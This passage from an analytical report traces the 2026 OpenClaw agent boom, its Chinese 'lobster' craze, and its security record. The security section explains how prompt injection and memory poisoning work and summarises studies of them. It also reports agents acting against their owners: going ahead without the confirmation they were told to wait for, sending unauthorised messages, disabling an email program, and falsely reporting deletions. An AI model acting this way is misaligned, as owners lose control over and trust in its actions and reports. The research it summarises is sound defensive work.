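| After 26 March | 1.6 million | Snyk |
| Low point, date unknown | 835,000 | Summify |
| Mid-June or later | 3.1 million | DepScope |
| July | 4.5 million | OpenClaw |
| Peak, probably July | 4.7 million | Summify |

Downloads most likely peaked in March, fell to 835,000, and then climbed to a much higher peak in July. 凤凰网 seems to have mistaken the March peak for the only one.

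npm counts each time a computer fetches a package, so OpenClaw's 4.7 million downloads in a single week in July could have come from far fewer people. The AI Corner treated the figure as a count of users, writing that "4.7 million people downloaded it in a single week". Amplifying's *npm downloads* reports that for one week in early May, daily installs of Codex jumped from about 1 million to between 13 and 46 million, then fell straight back. It is very unlikely that tens of millions of programmers took up Codex and dropped it within days. Companies test software automatically, and a single automated system can download the same package thousands of times.

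Updates also inflate the download count. OpenClaw published 106 releases in 230 days, or about 3.2 a week, so a user who installed all of them would add about 3.2 downloads to the weekly count. If every user had done so, 4.7 million downloads would have come from about 1.5 million installations, even without automated testing. Not everybody updates that often, but the example shows how far downloads can exceed installations. Because updates count as downloads, the count should have dropped in late July and August, when there was nothing new to install, even if no user had left.

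The npm count can also be too low, because it leaves out people who use a hosted version or get OpenClaw's technology inside another product, such as Microsoft's agent Scout. The July figures are consistent with somewhere between a few hundred thousand and the low millions of regular users, but also with a smaller number of users and a lot of automated downloads.

Stars have a different weakness, which is that each person can give a project only one. The total doesn't show when someone has lost interest, and growth must slow once most interested programmers have given their star. 凤凰网 says OpenClaw gained an average of 5,900 stars a day in February and March, but only about 800 a week in late August. The first number looks too high, because Willison counted about 114,000 stars at the end of January and Fudan's figure of 325,000 for 26 March implies a gain of about 3,800 a day. Even from that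 lower rate, the daily gain had fallen by about 97% by late August.

Updates do not affect stars and probably have little effect on visits, so the drop in both is good evidence that fewer new people were discovering OpenClaw. It is weak evidence about people who had already installed it, because they have no reason to visit the GitHub page once the program works.

The few figures that do count people are much smaller. By July nearly 30,000 people had signed up for ClawCon, which had held 34 events in 16 countries. By the time of Steinberger's talk, more than 18,000 people had reported a problem or proposed a change to the code. Both groups are far more committed than a typical user, so the total number of users is well above either figure. These figures are also a poor guide to use by ordinary people. OpenClawd, which had a strong incentive to exaggerate the product's appeal, conceded around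 the start of March that the "lot of people" who wanted OpenClaw were still "mostly developers". The foundation said in July that many of those now using it to make software had never written a line of code, but it did not say how many.

### Moltbook and the trouble with counting agents

Estimating the number of people from the number of agents is even harder. The best-known example is Moltbook, a Reddit-style social network for AI agents only, which opened in January. OpenClaw agents filled it with manifestos and discussions of their own consciousness. Some observers took this as a sign that machines were conspiring against their makers.

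Willison told the New York Times that "most of it is complete slop". Language models learn from text that includes a lot of science fiction, and when one agent posted about whether it was conscious, others replied by imitating those stories. But Willison also found some posts useful, such as one describing how an agent had built a way to control an Android phone at its owner's request. He took the site as evidence that agents had become much more powerful and that people wanted this sort of assistant.

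The second conclusion depends on how many people were involved and what they were doing. One person can run several agents, and each can have its own account. An agent that runs on a schedule can keep posting for weeks after its owner has stopped checking on it. Active Moltbook accounts are therefore not a count of active users, and a large number of them could belong to a fairly small number of enthusiasts.

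Steinberger thought humans drove much of the content, and Willison also suspected that some owners were telling their agents to post misleading things. This is plausible, but readers cannot tell from the posts whether it is true. An agent that writes a manifesto because its owner asked for one produces much the same text as an agent that got the idea from reading other agents' manifestos.

A case outside Moltbook shows how hard it is to tell whether an agent acted on its own. In February Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the charting software matplotlib, rejected a code change from an account that appeared to be an OpenClaw agent. The account then published a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. Shambaugh treated it as an AI's attempt to bully its way into the software. Willison thought an OpenClaw agent might well do this on its own, but pointed out that a person could easily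 prompt one to do it. The agent's anonymous operator later contacted Shambaugh.

### Who stayed, and who moved to Hermes

By the end of August, the remaining users mostly used OpenClaw for a few modest jobs. TechSpot found them using it to watch an inbox and report only important messages, scan a home network, compare flights, and organize film and music collections. These jobs suit an unreliable agent, because a mistake in a flight comparison, for example, does no harm unless someone books the flight. They are also much narrower than the range of tasks a general assistant would handle.

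Many newcomers were choosing other agents. Reddit users regularly recommended Hermes Agent, a free rival that the AI company Nous Research had released in late February. It works much like OpenClaw, with lasting memory and connections to messaging apps, and runs on the user's own machine. But it installs with a single command, and it came with a sandbox and approval requests for dangerous commands. It can also turn a completed task into a skill. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes wake-ups very similar to OpenClaw's. They run inside an existing conversation, so the agent still has the context, while separate scheduled jobs start afresh each time.

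According to 凤凰网, Hermes was gaining almost 9,000 stars a week in late August, more than ten times as many as OpenClaw. Stars are no better a measure of how many people used Hermes than of how many used OpenClaw, but they suggest that programmers were still interested in personal agents. Some of OpenClaw's decline came from people moving to a competitor, so it should not count in the four tests as people giving up on agents.

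Steinberger told the Y Combinator audience that he had stopped using OpenClaw himself. He had built it for his own convenience, and he said it was no longer fun once he was fixing bugs and answering security reports for everybody else.

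## The OpenClaw boom in China

China is where OpenClaw came closest to reaching the general public, and ordinary people there were probably more ready for personal agents in 2026 than people anywhere else. Setting up an agent became a craze in March, and people called it "raising lobsters" after the program's symbol. Chinese users also had an unusual amount of help from technology companies, which installed the program for free and raced to release simpler versions, and from several local governments, which offered subsidies.

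### Installers, then uninstallers

On Friday 6 March, nearly 1,000 people took their laptops to a free installation event at the Shenzhen headquarters of Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat (Cheng 2026, *'AI lobster' propels launch of localized Chinese products*). Xiong's *Raising Claws* describes engineers standing behind folding tables and setting up one machine at a time. People also queued outside the Beijing offices of the search company Baidu on 17 March, and Tencent held another event in Shenzhen on 21 March.

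People who didn't want to queue could pay someone to install OpenClaw for them. Cheng found remote installation for 50 to 300 yuan ($7 to $40) and in-person visits for about 500 yuan. The installer got full access to the customer's computer, and a Chinese university's safety notice warned that a dishonest one could plant malicious software or steal API keys.

People were soon charging to remove the program too. City News Service's *OpenClaw Frenzy Fades* (2026) shows an advertisement for doorstep removal at 299 yuan, which was circulating by 10 March, less than a week after the craze began. The shift from installation to removal was therefore much quicker than the two months reported by 凤凰网, which dates the uninstallers to April. An advertisement costs almost nothing to post, though, so this one doesn't show that many people wanted the service.

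### How many were ordinary people

Reporters disagreed about who was taking part. Sun (2026), in *China's OpenClaw Craze Amid Tencent's Launch of Related Products*, described the people queuing at Tencent as developers and AI enthusiasts. Like Ghaffary, Reuters' *OpenClaw Craze Turns Ordinary Chinese into 'Lobster' Farmers* (2026) described a broader crowd. It included Fan Xinquan, a 60-year-old former electronics worker who hoped an agent would organise his knowledge of the industry. Journalists can usually find a pensioner to interview at such an event, so Fan's presence is weak evidence about the rest of the crowd. The paid installers are better evidence that non-programmers took part, since a programmer could enter the few commands needed without paying someone 500 yuan.

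The largest number comes from 凤凰网's *腾讯QClaw将停运，轰轰烈烈的全民养虾运动画上句号* (2026), an article on the end of the craze. It reports that QClaw, Tencent's one-click version for individuals, passed several million users within a week of starting its internal test. QClaw's selling points were easy installation and control through WeChat, so most of these users were probably not programmers. But the article gives no source for the number and does not say whether it includes people who opened the program only once.

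Figures from the research firm QuestMobile suggest that few of them stayed. *QuestMobile2026 中国移动互联网半年报告* (杨, 2026) reports that 18 million people in China used AI programs installed on a PC in June, 20% more than a year earlier, or an increase of about 3 million. If several million people had taken up QClaw in March and kept using it, they could account for all of that growth, leaving none for other products. Either QuestMobile doesn't count programs like QClaw, or the figure of several million was too high, or most of those users had left by June.

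From this evidence, I can estimate the number of ordinary people involved only to within an order of magnitude. It was probably at least in the hundreds of thousands. Even ten million would have been less than 1% of China's 1.28 billion mobile internet users.

### What the companies released

Tencent alone released three main products built on OpenClaw's technology. QClaw let people control their home computers through WeChat, WorkBuddy did office work and connected to Tencent's document and business messaging apps, and Marvis managed the computer itself. Tencent also added to WeChat a "Clawbot" that could manage email, calendars and files, according to Global Voices' *China catches ‘lobster fever’ as cloud companies embrace OpenClaw* (2026).

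Its rivals followed within days. 中国证券报 (2026), a securities newspaper, listed ArkClaw from TikTok's owner, ByteDance; JVS Claw, a phone version from Alibaba; and products or installation services from Baidu, Xiaomi, Zhipu, MiniMax, Kimi and 360. According to The Wire China's *How the OpenClaw Frenzy Is Testing China’s AI Commitment*, dozens of Chinese companies released similar tools in a few weeks.

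The companies hoped that whoever controlled people's agents would control the next generation of apps. Some also sold the tokens that agents use. A moderate user spent tens of yuan a day on tokens, according to 环球网, a Chinese news site. At 30 yuan a day, a user would spend 900 yuan (about $130) a month, nearly twice the price of having someone come and install the program.

Several of these products, including ArkClaw and Moonshot's KimiClaw, ran in their makers' clouds. Users did not have to install anything or leave a computer on, but they gave up ownership of the agent and its data.

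### Subsidies for one-person companies

On 9 March, Shenzhen's Longgang district and a high-tech zone in Wuxi announced support for OpenClaw, Yicai reported in *China’s Shenzhen District, Wuxi Hi-Tech Zone Seek to Tap OpenClaw AI Popularity*. They were mainly trying to attract "one-person companies", in which a single founder uses AI in place of staff.

Longgang set out its terms in a draft for public comment, 龙岗区政府's *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施（征求意见稿）*. The district proposed to:

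- subsidise "lobster service zones" that install OpenClaw for free
- pay up to 2 million yuan to developers who contribute important code, publish skills for local industries or connect OpenClaw to robots and other devices
- cover up to 40% of what a company spends on an OpenClaw system, to a limit of 2 million yuan a year
- pay 30% of the price of a "lobster box", a storage device sold with an agent ready to use
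- invest up to 10 million yuan in a promising one-person company.

Other places offered similar deals. 中国证券报 reports that a zone in Hefei promised projects up to 10 million yuan in computing vouchers, a district of Hangzhou set up a 50 million yuan fund, and a development in Changzhou set up a 100 million yuan fund.

These sums are maximums, and Longgang's draft leaves its start date blank, so they don't show how much anyone received. Nearly all the money was for businesses. Someone who wanted help with email and flights could have benefited from the free installation and perhaps the lobster box, but the district would not have paid for the tokens.

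### What the authorities warned about

The national cyber emergency response team issued a risk alert on the evening of 10 March, a day after Longgang's announcement. It called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile", China Daily (2026) reported. On 11 March a vulnerability database run by the industry ministry followed with "six dos and six don'ts", which Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) summarised in English. The full guidelines give this advice:

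| Do | Don't |
|---|---|
| Install the latest official version and back up before updating | Use old versions or copies from third parties |
| Check whether the agent is reachable from the internet | Expose it to the internet |
| Grant only the permissions a task needs, and confirm deletions and data transfers | Install it from an administrator account |
| Read a skill's code before installing it | Use skills that ask for a password, a ZIP download or a script |
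| Use browser protections, and disconnect if anything looks suspicious | Open unknown websites and links or read untrusted documents |
| Fix vulnerabilities and follow official alerts | Turn off detailed logs |

The database's guidance for government bodies, companies and individuals consisted of recommendations, with no penalties. It was stricter about offices, where it said companies should prohibit unapproved agents on internal networks. For personal assistants, it recommended keeping the agent out of sensitive folders and encrypting API keys.

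Most of the advice is sensible, but a retired electronics worker cannot be expected to review a skill's code. The rule against untrusted documents is even harder to follow, because one of a personal agent's main jobs is to read an inbox full of messages from strangers.

The only outright bans applied to the state sector. In the days before 11 March, government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Bloomberg Law's *China Moves to Curb OpenClaw AI Use at Banks, State Agencies* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that several had to disclose existing installations for checks and possible removal. The ban also covered some employees' personal phones on the company's network, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026).

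Another document advised that industrial firms should in principle not give OpenClaw system-level permissions, because a wrong command could stop a production line or damage equipment, 环球网 reported. On 22 March, the emergency response team and an industry association published recommendations for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers (Cui, 2026, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*).

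China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom* found no unified central policy and suggested that Beijing was tacitly letting local governments experiment while it worried about security. Local and central policy conflicted less than the headlines implied, because local governments wanted companies to build products with OpenClaw, while the central authorities wanted it off state computers and better protected elsewhere. Wuxi even proposed an AI compliance centre. Futian, another Shenzhen district, deployed its own "Government Lobster" to help front-line staff and relied on the government cloud's security, according to Shenzhen Government Online. Longgang's free installations are harder to reconcile with the warnings, because they would have put a program with fragile default settings on the computers of people who could not fix those settings.

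None of these documents banned private citizens from using OpenClaw at home. The warnings may have discouraged some people, but they can't explain why so many who had already installed OpenClaw stopped using it.

### Why people stopped

Many people had little for the agent to do. On 12 March, a week into the craze, Wallstreetcn joked in the title of *The big companies' Claw have brought "Lobster Equality"* (2026) that half the "lobsters", as OpenClaw agents were nicknamed, were forecasting the weather. An expert quoted by 环球网 (2026) that month said OpenClaw suited people with a lasting need for AI, not those who would want it one day and forget it the next.

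Those who did find a use for it ran into problems with reliability. In its account of QClaw, 凤凰网 reported that the agents handled simple, fixed procedures well but often failed when a web page or document changed its format. Users then had to adjust the skill and try again, which took many of them longer than doing the job by hand. By 6 April, Global Voices had similarly written that a local agent was often too slow to set up, too difficult and too expensive for non-technical people.

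QClaw's one-click installation removed the obstacle that Steinberger had deliberately left in place, but 凤凰网 says that users still left quickly once the novelty wore off.

On 24 September Tencent announced that it would shut QClaw down on 24 December 2026. It immediately stopped accepting new users and offered refunds and a way to move conversations to WorkBuddy. In *小龙虾，散场了* (2026), a technology columnist reported seeing only a few people share the news, typically with the comment that they had expected it.

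凤凰网 argues that Tencent preferred WorkBuddy to QClaw because businesses pay and individuals mostly don't, not because QClaw was a technical failure. This has some merit, but the two explanations overlap, because people might have paid for a personal agent that reliably saved them time. According to the same article, other companies also dropped their consumer versions and turned to business customers and developers.

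### Did users move to other Chinese apps?

Some users switched from general agents to office agents. Tencent moved QClaw's users towards WorkBuddy, a tool for office work, and 凤凰网's September article on Steinberger says that office agents could do 90% of what general agents did, with simpler pricing and less effort. But neither that article nor the one on Tencent's move says how many people switched. WorkBuddy's success would also only partly support a forecast about personal assistants, because it is built for office work.

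The big Chinese AI apps have huge audiences. 杜 and 罗 (2026), in *AI App月报*, give these monthly active users for July:

| App | Monthly active users |
|---|---|
| Doubao (ByteDance) | 529 million |
| Quark (Alibaba) | 192 million |
| Qianwen (Alibaba) | 177 million |
| DeepSeek | 139 million |
| Kimi (Moonshot) | 42 million |

Most of these people were probably using a chatbot, not an agent, and the figures don't look like a migration. Doubao had stayed above 500 million users since March and grew by only 0.17% in July, while Qianwen and DeepSeek each lost about 15% of their users that month. Kimi grew by 62%, but this followed the release of its new model, Kimi K3.

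Totals for the whole market are harder to interpret. *QuestMobile 2026全景生态流量秋季报告* (杨, 2026) reports 537 million monthly users of AI apps in August and 1.16 billion users of general AI assistants in September. The second number covers assistants on several kinds of device, so it probably includes many users whose assistant came with a phone or another app. The research firms also count differently. The July figure for Doubao alone is higher than QuestMobile's June total of 499 million for all AI-native apps.

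WeChat could change the situation because it already has the users. Tencent began a limited test of Xiaowei, an assistant inside the app, in the second quarter, according to 月狐数据 (2026).

### Momentum, and the gap with American models

Along with his forecast, Steinberger said that China was gaining momentum, but that a considerable gap remained between its best models and the best American ones.

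If Steinberger meant the use of agents, his timing was poor. By 30 March, people offering to uninstall OpenClaw had been advertising for nearly three weeks, and the first peak in its downloads had passed. His forecast therefore starts from near the height of the Chinese boom, and the people who quit afterwards count against it.

The evidence supports him better if he meant models. Epoch AI, a research group, found in May that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. On its general index, the gap was about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The leading open-weight models are Chinese and the leading closed ones are American, so this is a reasonable estimate of the gap between the two countries.

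By December, open-weight models lagged closed ones by about three months on a different general index, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines many tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 led by then with 368.

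The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Moonshot had also been selling access to Kimi since 23 October, so Chinese users could use a model of that standard only about 52 days after Fable 5.1. But American companies may have better models that they have not released.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity. On 16 October Epoch AI put it at six to seven months, as Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, explains. This estimate uses an index of cybersecurity tests only, on which the best open model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu. It predates Kimi K3.1 Pro. The British government's AI Security Institute got a similar result for slightly older Chinese models, four to seven months, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

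The gap between Kimi and the best American model can change quickly. In October, Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi had scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's separate Intelligence Index, against 58 for the best American model. The gap had previously been 12 points, according to 佘 (2026) in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a commentary on two quiet months for Chinese AI. By 4 December it was back to 11 or 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

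Steinberger was right that there was a gap, and there still is. Whether three or four months is "considerable" depends on the use. A lag that long matters a lot to a company defending its network against the newest American models, but much less to somebody who wants to check in for a flight. 佘 reports that Kimi scored 65.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents.

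The gap is also a poor explanation for the end of the boom. Chinese users complained about setup, cost and tasks that broke when a web page changed, but users elsewhere had many of the same complaints even with the best American models.

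## OpenClaw's security failures and the hammer argument

Concerns about OpenClaw extended beyond China. Security researchers in several countries found ways to attack it in 2026, and some users lost data or money without any attacker being involved. In Tokyo, Steinberger answered such worries with two arguments, one about hammers and one about difficult installation. The strength of these arguments depends on what went wrong and for whom.

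### How prompt injection works

A personal agent holds private data, reads text from strangers, and can send messages or fill in forms. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta", and Krebs on Security (2026) quotes his warning that an attacker can easily trick such an agent into sending out private data. Removing any one of these capabilities prevents the theft. But an agent needs all three to check in for a flight, because it must know the booking, read the airline's emails and web pages, and submit a form.

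The weak point is how a language model takes in text. An ordinary email program keeps its instructions apart from the emails it displays, but a model receives the user's request, the memory files and the emails as one stretch of text and infers from the wording what to do. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), a study that classifies agents by their design, calls the separation of instructions from data an unsolved problem.

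Suppose a traveller asks an agent to summarise the day's emails about a trip. One is a newsletter from a luggage shop, which has added a line in pale type at the bottom asking any AI assistant to finish by recommending its suitcases. The traveller would never notice the line, but the agent reads it and may end an otherwise accurate summary with praise for the suitcases. The shop doesn't have to break into anything, because the agent already has permission to read the email and write to its owner. If the line had asked for the traveller's booking reference instead, the agent might have sent it using the same permissions.

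AI companies train models to ignore such requests, which makes the attack fail more often but does not prevent it entirely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In one of the 41 scenarios, a fake marketing email told the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no hint of it. The overall success rate was about 3.2%, ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

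The contestants could see the agent's conversation before they wrote their attack, which a stranger usually can't, so Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for a single exchange. But a stranger can send the same email to many people. Even at a 0.1% success rate, an email that reached 100,000 agents would fool about 100 of them.

Those models date from 2025, and resistance has improved since. In June Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company behind the competition. Resistance also depends on the setting. According to VentureBeat's analysis of Anthropic's February figures, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never worked in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical screen, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time, even with safeguards on. A personal agent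 that clicks through websites is more like the second case.

If an agent has a lasting memory, one successful injection can affect it for weeks. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) connected OpenClaw to live accounts with Gmail and the payment service Stripe, and tried to make it cause 12 kinds of harm, such as unauthorised refunds and deleted files. They planted false information in one session and made a request that relied on it in a later one. Averaged over four models, the agent took the harmful action without asking in 24.6% of cases when nothing had been planted, and in 74.4% when its memory contained false facts, such as an invented business habit that made refunds look routine.

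Wang and colleagues put their text straight into the agent's Telegram chat, so the experiment shows what happens once false facts get in, but not how often a stranger could get them in. They also told the agent to wait for its owner's approval before changing its memory. This cut the success rate for planting false facts from 87% to 5%, but it also held up about 94% of legitimate changes, so an owner would have to approve nearly everything the agent learned.

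### Flaws in the software

OpenClaw also had ordinary bugs. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) explains the best known, which let an attacker take over an agent with one click. Versions before 2026.1.29 took the address of a Gateway from a web link, connected to it automatically and sent it the token that proves the owner's identity. If the address belonged to an attacker, anyone who clicked the link gave the attacker control of the agent and, through it, the computer. The project fixed this in late January, before the boom in China.

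Li and colleagues list four ways to bypass approval requests, which OpenClaw recommends as protection for important actions. In one, a user who chose "always allow" approved only the outer part of a command, and an attacker could later change what was inside it.

Assessments of OpenClaw's overall security record differ depending on who is counting. In a post on the project's website, Steinberger wrote that it had received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April, of which it published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. It accepted 14 of the 109 reports labelled critical. He blamed careless researchers who wanted credit for a frightening discovery. One example he gave was the complaint that an agent that runs commands lets people run commands.

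Some of that is surely right, since other free software projects were also flooded with bad reports. But the OpenClaw project uses its own list of expected behaviour to decide which reports are invalid, and that list includes much of what worries outsiders. Even by his count, the project accepted 535 reports in under four months, which is a lot for a program with access to people's email.

In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July and 358 GitHub issues labelled as security problems. They kept the 162 posts and 180 issues that described a concrete problem, and found 521 instances of known types of weakness in them. Just over a third involved access, such as an unprotected Gateway or an agent that went beyond its permissions. Another 18% involved exposed data, and 17% involved injection.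 They did not check whether attackers could exploit each weakness, and people who post about a problem are not typical users.

The most encouraging evidence is a September audit by the security firm Trail of Bits. It confirmed 24 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, two of high severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a machine-made summary of the project's announcement. The project fixed all those that needed action. The audit was part of OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a programme that helps free software projects find and fix flaws. OpenAI employs Steinberger, so it had an interest in the result, but Trail of Bits had its own reputation to protect.

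### Installations open to the internet

A Gateway is meant to accept connections only from its own computer. In early March, Krebs on Security reported that Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' defences for a living, had found hundreds that accepted connections from anyone. Through one of these, a stranger could read months of private messages, copy every password and key the agent used, write to the owner's contacts in the owner's name, and change what the agent showed its owner.

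By late March the reported numbers were far larger. Li and colleagues cite checks that found more than 500,000 installations reachable from the internet, over 15,000 of which had known flaws that would let an attacker run commands. The first number is hard to believe because Wang and colleagues cite an estimate of a little over 220,000 OpenClaw installations in total, though that estimate may be from an earlier date. The second number is more useful, but it doesn't measure how many installations were actually broken into.

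Li and colleagues blame faulty Docker settings, cloud hosting and users' own choices. One user quoted in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) believed that OpenClaw's default settings opened the Gateway to everyone. The project's documentation contradicts this, but many ready-made setups did open it to everyone, and people who used them probably wouldn't have known that these weren't the default settings.

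### Malicious skills

Criminals found it easier to trick users into installing malicious skills. Publishing a skill on ClawHub required only a text file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). In a campaign known as ClawHavoc, criminals gave their skills names similar to those of popular ones and inflated the download counts. The skills installed programs that stole saved passwords, API keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Koi Security, which had begun checking the catalogue in late January, disclosed the campaign on 1 February.

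*MalSkillBench* (2026) analyses 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, 86.3% of which required the user or the agent to first install other software, which was the malware.

Estimates of the number of malicious skills vary widely. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) gives Koi's early figures, *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) describes a manual check, and *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites the broadest search.

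| Malicious skills found | Where and how | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 341 of 2,857 | ClawHub, Koi's first audit | *ClawHub Security Signals* |
| At least 1,184 | ClawHub, traced to 12 accounts by 5 February | *Towards Secure Agent Skills* |
| 824 of about 10,700 | ClawHub, a later scan by Bitdefender | Li and colleagues |
| 76 | ClawHub, confirmed by hand, with many flagged skills left unchecked | *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* |
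| 157 of 98,380 | Several public catalogues, confirmed by behaviour | *SKILLLITE* |

The share ranges from 12% to 0.16%. Some of the difference comes from the standard of proof, and some from a few accounts flooding one catalogue in one month. A person who picked a skill at random in February ran a serious risk, but this was not true of skills in general.

Scanning offers limited protection. Zheng and colleagues cite a comparison of three scanners on 67,453 skills submitted to ClawHub. Of the skills flagged, over 80% were flagged by only one scanner and just 0.69% by all three. ClawHub's moderators also handled about 460 appeals in one month from authors who said the system had wrongly flagged their skills. In June, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* that researchers were still finding new malicious skills, including two that stole data from Macs.

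These are counts of skills, not victims. According to one Reddit post collected by Akhond and colleagues, developers installed a skill that took their cloud credentials, so there probably were thefts, but nobody seems to know how many.

### Damage without an attacker

Summer Yue's lost emails are the best-known accident, and Akhond and colleagues found others on Reddit. One user's agent started sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. Another user's agent got stuck repeating a failed task overnight and used about two million tokens in six hours. Both accounts are anonymous, but neither is surprising.

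*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes stranger failures, which occurred when twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead six OpenClaw agents that had email accounts and access to files. One agent was supposed to keep a secret but had no tool for deleting the relevant email, so it disabled its entire email program. Agents also reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. Christoph Riedl, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that a user can correct a chatbot by saying "That's not what I meant", but that this doesn't help once an agent has acted.

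Steinberger objected in his post that the team had given the agents broad access, with guardrails disabled and no sandboxing, and that OpenClaw is meant for one trusted person per agent. The objection is fair about the attacks by strangers. It is weaker on sandboxing, because ordinary users do not get it by default either. An agent that wrongly reports success is also a problem for a single trusted owner.

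In January Willison had predicted much worse, a "Challenger disaster" in which attackers would hijack coding agents and cause real economic damage. On 27 September he wrote that there had been plenty of noise about agent security, but that this disaster "hasn't really played out". This is a useful check on the laboratory results, because attackers may find it harder to reach agents than researchers do, or may still have easier ways to make money. But he was writing about coding agents, and the theft of a few hundred wallets across several countries would be serious for the owners without being widely seen as a disaster.

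### The hammer argument

AFP asked Steinberger whether he was concerned that people could use OpenClaw for illicit purposes. He said he did worry a bit. But if you build a hammer, he told Forster, "you can hurt yourself", and he asked whether that meant nobody should build hammers any more. The argument has three premises:

1. A hammer can injure the person who uses it.
2. People should be free to make hammers anyway.
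3. OpenClaw resembles a hammer in the ways that make the second premise true.

Hardly anyone would dispute the first two premises. People tolerate hammers because the injuries fall mostly on the user, come mostly from careless use, and are easy to foresee. The third premise therefore holds only if the same is roughly true of OpenClaw.

The harm does not fall mostly on the user. Steinberger was asked about people who misuse the tool against others, and his answer did not address that. In January an attacker hid an instruction in the title of a bug report for Cline, a coding assistant. An AI system that sorted the reports followed the instruction, and the attacker then exploited further flaws to put a malicious package into an official update. According to Krebs on Security, the update installed OpenClaw with full access on thousands of computers whose owners had not asked for it. An agent's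 mistakes can also hurt other people, such as the stranger who lost a place on the waiting list for an Australian gym class.

Steinberger could reply that burglars use hammers, and that the law punishes the burglar, not the toolmaker. This is a good answer to the Cline case, where the flaw was in another company's product, but a weak one to the gym class case, because the user had only asked for a place and no person chose to cancel someone else's.

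The harm also doesn't come mostly from careless use. Yue told the agent to wait for confirmation, and it went ahead without it. But cars and power saws also fail in careful hands, and nobody concludes that companies should stop making them. The makers improve them, and OpenClaw's maintainers have likewise fixed many flaws. A saw is a better comparison than a hammer, but it sets a higher standard, because people expect a saw to come with its guard fitted, while OpenClaw's sandbox is off until the user turns it on.

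The evidence is mixed on whether users can see the risk. An expert told Fortune (2026) that most average users were unlikely to fully understand the security problems. Zheng and colleagues write that non-technical people may not recognise a danger, know what to do about it, or be able to do it. A successful prompt injection can also leave no trace in the agent's reply. But the users in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* saw that the danger lay in what they let the agent access. One was afraid to connect it to company data, and another ran it on a rented server to keep it away from personal files.

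Those users could be careful without understanding prompt injection, just as people can stay out of a fuse box without understanding electricity. In IBM's *OpenClaw, Moltbook and the future of AI agents*, the researcher Kaoutar El Maghraoui similarly judged personal use on a separate device to be less risky. A separate device protects the files on the main computer, but not the inbox, which the agent can open from any device.

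The hammer argument is therefore a reasonable defence of publishing OpenClaw for people who can judge what access to give it, but it does not justify handing the software to people who can't. The security firm CertiK advised non-technical users to wait for a more mature version.

### The argument for difficult installation

Steinberger seems to have agreed, since he kept installation difficult so that people would learn the basics first. This works only if knowing the basics makes people safer, the difficulty makes them learn the basics or give up, and they have no easy way around it.

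Knowing the basics probably helps, but Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, still lost the emails. Steinberger could fairly answer that one accident proves little and that experts are more likely to isolate an agent or limit its access.

Typing settings at a command line was also a poor test of whether someone understood the risks, because they could copy every command from a video without reading about prompt injection. James Wilson, an editor at the security news show Risky Business, told Krebs on Security that he thought a lot of people were just starting OpenClaw on their laptops with no isolation at all. The installation may even have made users less wary of attacks like ClawHavoc, whose skills used fake error messages to persuade them to paste in a command. Someone who had just pasted in a dozen commands without understanding them would have had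 little reason to question another.

In its defence, the difficulty must have kept some people out, perhaps those who would have come to most harm, though nobody can count the accidents this prevented. It also gave the project some time to fix its worst flaws.

That protection ended as soon as others sold a way around it. In China, the buyers were the people he had hoped to slow down, and they skipped the reading. The easy version was not necessarily safer, either. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) includes a test of QClaw, Tencent's one-click version, in which 113 of 205 attacks succeeded, including 85.7% of those aimed at passwords and keys.

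It would be unfair to hold Steinberger responsible for what Tencent released. But OpenClaw's open licence let anyone remove the obstacle, and doing so became more profitable as OpenClaw grew more popular.

Keeping installation difficult permanently would contradict his forecast about ordinary people. The charitable reading is that he meant it to be difficult only until the software was safe enough to be easy to install. This fits his remark that there were still things to improve. On this reading, version 2.0, with its simpler setup, is a test of whether the software is safe enough.

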